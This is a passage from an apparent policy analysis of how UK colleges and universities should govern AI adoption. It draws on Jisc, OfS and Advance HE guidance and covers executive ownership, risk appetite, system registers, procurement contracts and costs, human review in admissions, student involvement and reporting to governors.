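The OfS and Advance HE offer institutions prompts for reflecting on and developing their approach to AI. Jisc's advice is more directive. Research Information's *New Jisc framework helps leaders on AI adoption* (2026) reported that Jisc launched the framework on 3 November, eight days before the OfS published. Much of the framework was a year old, because Jisc's *A strategic framework for AI in colleges and universities* (2025) had already set out its three main parts: skills, technology and governance.

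The current version, Jisc's *Leading AI in colleges and universities*, lists five decisions that senior leaders can't delegate:

1. Whether AI is a driver of change or a risk to manage. Jisc accepts either answer, but warns that without one, staff will guess.
2. How much risk to accept.
3. Whether to pay for AI centrally or leave departments to find the time and money.
4. Which member of the executive is responsible.
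5. What AI means for academic standards.

At a minimum, leaders should name the person responsible for AI, state their risk appetite in one or two sentences and commission an implementation plan. Naming someone is a decision that anyone can check, whereas a committee can discuss a reflection prompt without deciding anything.

Jisc is less helpful on assessment because it asks leaders to agree a position on standards without recommending one. The OfS and Advance HE lean towards secure assessment. Leaders therefore need Jisc's framework to organise the work and the OfS's advice on assessment.

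The two also differ on who should decide. Jisc warns against "quiet delegation to course or module leaders" on academic standards, while Fleming and Harrison-Graves say that institutions and academics know best what will work in their own contexts. A sensible division would have the executive set a minimum, such as secure evidence for every learning outcome of a degree, and academics choose how to provide it.

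### Who is responsible

Vasileiou (2026) warns in *The next university crisis will not be about students using AI* that procurement, cybersecurity, data protection and academic governance may each be responsible for part of the problem, with nobody responsible for all of it. Suppose a chatbot gives students the wrong resit deadline. Marketing bought it, IT runs it and the registry wrote the web page it used, so each can reasonably say that the mistake was someone else's.

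Jisc considers fragmented ownership the most common reason that adoption stalls, and wants one executive owner with a group drawn from across the institution. A deputy vice-chancellor, or a pro vice-chancellor for education working closely with the registrar, would usually be a better owner than the chief information officer, who is an obvious candidate but usually has no authority over assessment, where the regulatory risk is greatest. The owner needs the power to switch a system off. Each system also needs its own named manager, because the executive owner won't do routine checks such as reading chatbot transcripts.

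The statement of risk appetite can be short. Jisc suggests being bolder in teaching and administration and more cautious with assessment, research and sensitive data. A university might write:

> Staff may use approved AI tools for drafting, teaching materials and routine administration. AI must not decide marks, admissions or misconduct cases. Staff must not give AI health or disciplinary records without the data protection officer's approval.

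A member of staff can apply that on a Tuesday afternoon, which is hard to do with a commitment to "innovate responsibly".

### What the institution already uses

Few executives could list every AI system their institution uses. Vasileiou points out that AI increasingly comes as part of software that universities already use for recruitment, research or administration, so a list of tools with "AI" in the name will miss much of it.

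The owner can build a register by asking departments what they use, asking finance staff to look for AI subscriptions in expense claims, and asking IT staff to check which AI features suppliers have switched on in existing software. People will be more honest if the university promises not to punish anyone who reports an unapproved tool in the first month. If 60 departments each spend two hours on this, the total is 120 hours, or a little over three weeks of one person's time.

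For each system, the register should record:

- its purpose, manager and cost
- the data it can see
- whether its output affects a decision about a person
- what staff will do if it stops working.

Systems that affect decisions about people need attention first. A tool that suggests titles for newsletters can wait.

The institution can also use the register to check any claim it makes about its progress. Jisc's *AI maturity toolkit for tertiary education* (2026) places most colleges and universities between "operational", where everyday AI tools are used everywhere, and "embedded", where AI is part of strategy and the institution monitors its systems continuously. That sounds further along than what the OfS and Advance HE describe. One reason may be that Jisc's stages mainly cover tools, skills and processes, so an institution can reach them without showing that its assessments withstand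 AI.

### Which tools to buy, and on what terms

Jisc wants institutions to have a small set of trusted tools and to share or buy them instead of building their own. It negotiates licences for such tools, so it has an interest in this advice, but most universities would struggle to maintain their own AI system. Wonkhe's *Jisc explains procuring AI the sensible way* (2026) reports that Jisc's "call to suppliers" encourages institutions to treat buying AI like buying anything else.

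The price of AI is harder to predict than that of most software. Jisc warns that flat licence fees are giving way to charges based on use, including background use by tools that institutions already own. For example, if 500 staff each gave an AI agent ten tasks a week for 44 weeks, at a hypothetical 20p a task, the bill would be £44,000. If staff doubled their use and a new version needed three times as much computing for each task, the bill would rise to £264,000 without anyone signing a new contract. A university should therefore insist on a spending cap and monthly figures for each department. In a joint statement in October, education and research bodies called on AI companies to be more open about costs and to let them adapt to new technology without extra fees (Times Higher Education, *Universities push for AI firms to be more transparent on costs*, 2026).

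The contract should state whether the supplier may train its models on what staff and students enter, and should prohibit this for student work and personal data. It should also state where the supplier stores the data, which other companies can see it, and when the supplier will delete it. Vasileiou asks what happens if a supplier changes the underlying model. A contract can require notice of such changes, so that the university can repeat its tests before students use the new version.

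Students usually own the copyright in their essays, so a university needs a proper basis for putting those essays into a marking tool. Publishers' licences for library journals may also restrict the use of AI. A broad restriction could stop a dissertation student from asking the university's own AI tool to explain an article, even if the tool keeps no copy. Jisc's *Why AI Due Diligence is Crucial for Education and Research* (2024) recommends guidance on resisting such clauses and argues that universities will negotiate better if they take the same position.

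The University of Birmingham's *AI tools licensing review guidance* adds two checks. Staff must confirm that a web tool meets the legal accessibility standard for universities, and mustn't assume that nobody needs it, because many people don't disclose a disability. They should also avoid licences in which the university promises to cover the supplier's losses (an indemnity). The liability could be unlimited, and a lecturer who clicks "accept" probably has no authority to take it on.

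### Enquiries, admissions and student support

Jisc's *A pathway towards responsible ethical AI* advises leaders to judge each use of AI against what the institution is trying to achieve. Automating emails to students may suit a university that mainly wants to reduce workload, but not one that wants students to know their tutors better. Jisc also asks for proof that a tool works, starting with small pilots.

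Vasileiou's rule for human review is that the greater the consequences of a decision, the more scrutiny it needs. Applied to three common services, it might give these limits:

| Service | What AI can handle | What a person must handle |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiries | Term dates, opening hours, where to find a form | Visas, fee status, individual appeals, and anyone who asks for a person |
| Admissions | Acknowledging applications, spotting missing documents | Every rejection, and judgements about unusual qualifications |
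| Student support | Booking appointments, sending reminders | Any sign that a student is at risk, and decisions on hardship funds or extensions |

Answers to even simple enquiries need checking. A chatbot that answers 30,000 questions in September and gets 98% right still gives 600 wrong answers. A staff member's mistake usually affects one caller, but a chatbot with last year's fee table may mislead everyone who asks about fees. Testing the chatbot each week on the 50 most common questions would catch that kind of error sooner than reading random conversations.

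In admissions, tutors may approve AI's recommendations without properly reviewing the applications. People often accept AI's wrong answers, as the puzzle experiments on "cognitive surrender" showed, so an admissions tutor should read each application before seeing AI's recommendation. A tutor who approves 60 rejections an hour spends only a minute on each, which is too little for a proper review. If a university makes a significant decision about applicants without meaningful human involvement, UK data protection law lets them contest it and ask for a person to intervene.

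AI agents need tighter limits than chatbots because they can act as well as answer. Jisc's maturity toolkit advises institutions to decide which tasks to give an agent, which to leave to people and what access the agent needs. For example, an agent that drafts replies to applicants could start with read-only access to records, and a member of staff could send each email.

Every service also needs a plan for when its AI fails. Vasileiou wants universities to include AI in the planning they already do for cyberattacks and the loss of buildings. An enquiries team that has halved its staff because of a chatbot will struggle if the chatbot fails in August, during clearing, when applicants without a place phone universities to find one.

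### How students take part

Manchester's groups include students, and ARU says its students help devise uses of AI in "labs". Membership is useful only if students see the issues before the university decides. They should have access to the register, the list of incidents and any proposal to use AI in decisions about students.

One or two elected representatives can't speak for everyone affected. Before a support chatbot goes live, the university could pay 20 students to try it, including disabled students, commuters and people who speak English as a second language. They will ask things the project team didn't think of, such as whether a hardship grant affects their benefits. The group should also include students who object to AI. Jisc notes that public opinion has moved sharply, that concerns about jobs, the environment and creative work are now mainstream, and that staff and students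 hold strong and differing views.

The students' union can also ask the university to explain its position in writing, using the paragraphs of the report and guide that Wonkhe picked out for unions. A university with a register and a named owner should be able to reply within a week or two.

### What the governing body should see

The governing body, usually called the council or board of governors, is responsible for the whole institution. Jisc expects it to receive regular reports on AI and publishes 16 questions for boards and senior teams to ask.

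Many reports will be full of licences, pilots and training sessions. Vasileiou objects that such numbers measure adoption and say little about whether a university uses AI responsibly. A one-page report twice a year could cover:

- how many learning outcomes have no secure evidence, for each degree
- how many systems affect decisions about people, and how many of those lack an impact assessment
- what went wrong, who noticed and how long it took
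- spending against forecast
- what has improved for students or staff, compared with a measurement from before the change.

The last item is easy to inflate. A claim such as "AI saved 10,000 hours" often comes from multiplying the number of users by a guess at how much time each saved. If a chatbot has reduced the enquiries team's work, the team should be answering difficult questions faster or dealing with fewer easy ones. Governors should ask for those figures instead.

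Governors should worry more about a report that lists no incidents than one that lists several. In an institution with thousands of users, somebody has almost certainly uploaded a file to an AI tool that should not have it.

### Money and method

McVitty's complaint that leaders lack money and a roadmap applies to all of this work. Leaders have to protect quality now while leaving room for larger changes to teaching that they can't yet predict. McVitty thinks the report underemphasises these difficulties and offers too few examples of how to deal with them.

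In May 2025 the OfS reported that 43% of institutions in England expected a deficit for 2024-25. Pension costs are one cause, particularly at former polytechnics and other post-1992 universities, where most academics belong to the Teachers' Pension Scheme. According to Universities UK, the minister Baroness Smith acknowledged that employers' contributions had risen from 16.48% of salary in 2019 to 28.6%. For a university with £40 million of salaries in the scheme, that is about £4.8 million more a year. Smith expected the rate to fall significantly from 2027-28, which is too late to help fund this year's assessments.

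The OfS prefers to let each institution choose its own method, which makes sense when a conservatoire and a medical school need different ones. But this doesn't address McVitty's point, because that freedom is of limited use to a leader who can't find or afford a tested method.

Jisc and Advance HE offer some help. Jisc has templates, a companion guide on implementation, and groups in which staff compare what they have tried. It also ran a year-long pilot of AI in marking and feedback, which finished in August 2026, with a report due in the autumn. Advance HE plans further research during 2026-27 alongside its programme for leaders, and it plans to run a Change Academy in early 2027. Its past Change Academies brought together teams from several institutions to work on their own projects. That format suits McVitty's request for the "how" better than another report would, but the 2027 academy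 will come too late for most of this academic year's assessments, and a college with one overstretched quality manager may have no team to send.

McVitty is therefore right about money and partly right about method. Naming an owner, writing two sentences on risk and compiling a register cost little, and Jisc explains what to do. Supervising more assessment, training staff and buying licences cost far more, and leaders have less tested advice on doing them across a whole university. An institution with very little money should start with the register and the most exposed final-year assessments, and postpone any new chatbot.

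### A one-page test for outsiders

A governor, journalist, parent or students' union officer can learn a lot by asking for a few documents. Some should already be public, though HEPI noted when it published Illingworth's findings that many universities' AI policies are hard to find online. Most universities are subject to the Freedom of Information Act and normally have 20 working days to answer a request. They may have good reason to withhold suppliers' prices or exam questions, but not the name of the executive in charge.

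| Ask for | A weak answer |
|---|---|
| The name of the executive responsible for AI, and what that person can stop | "AI is everyone's responsibility" |
| The statement of risk appetite | A list of values that rules nothing out |
| The register of AI systems | A list of approved chatbots, with nothing about AI inside other software |
| The latest check of which assessments AI can complete | "Our policy prohibits unauthorised use" |
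| A map of secure assessment for one degree | The number of exams, without the learning outcomes they cover |
| The impact assessment for one system that affects students | The supplier's brochure, or an assessment dated after the launch |
| The rules on human review in admissions and student support | "There is always a human in the loop", with no record of anyone changing a decision |
| Minutes showing what students said about a proposal | A student's name on the attendance list |
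| The last AI report to the governing body | Counts of licences and training sessions, and no incidents |

A page on each of these can be enough for a small college, but a large university could still fail after producing 200 pages. The outsider can check by choosing one system from the register and asking its manager what the system last got wrong and what changed as a result.
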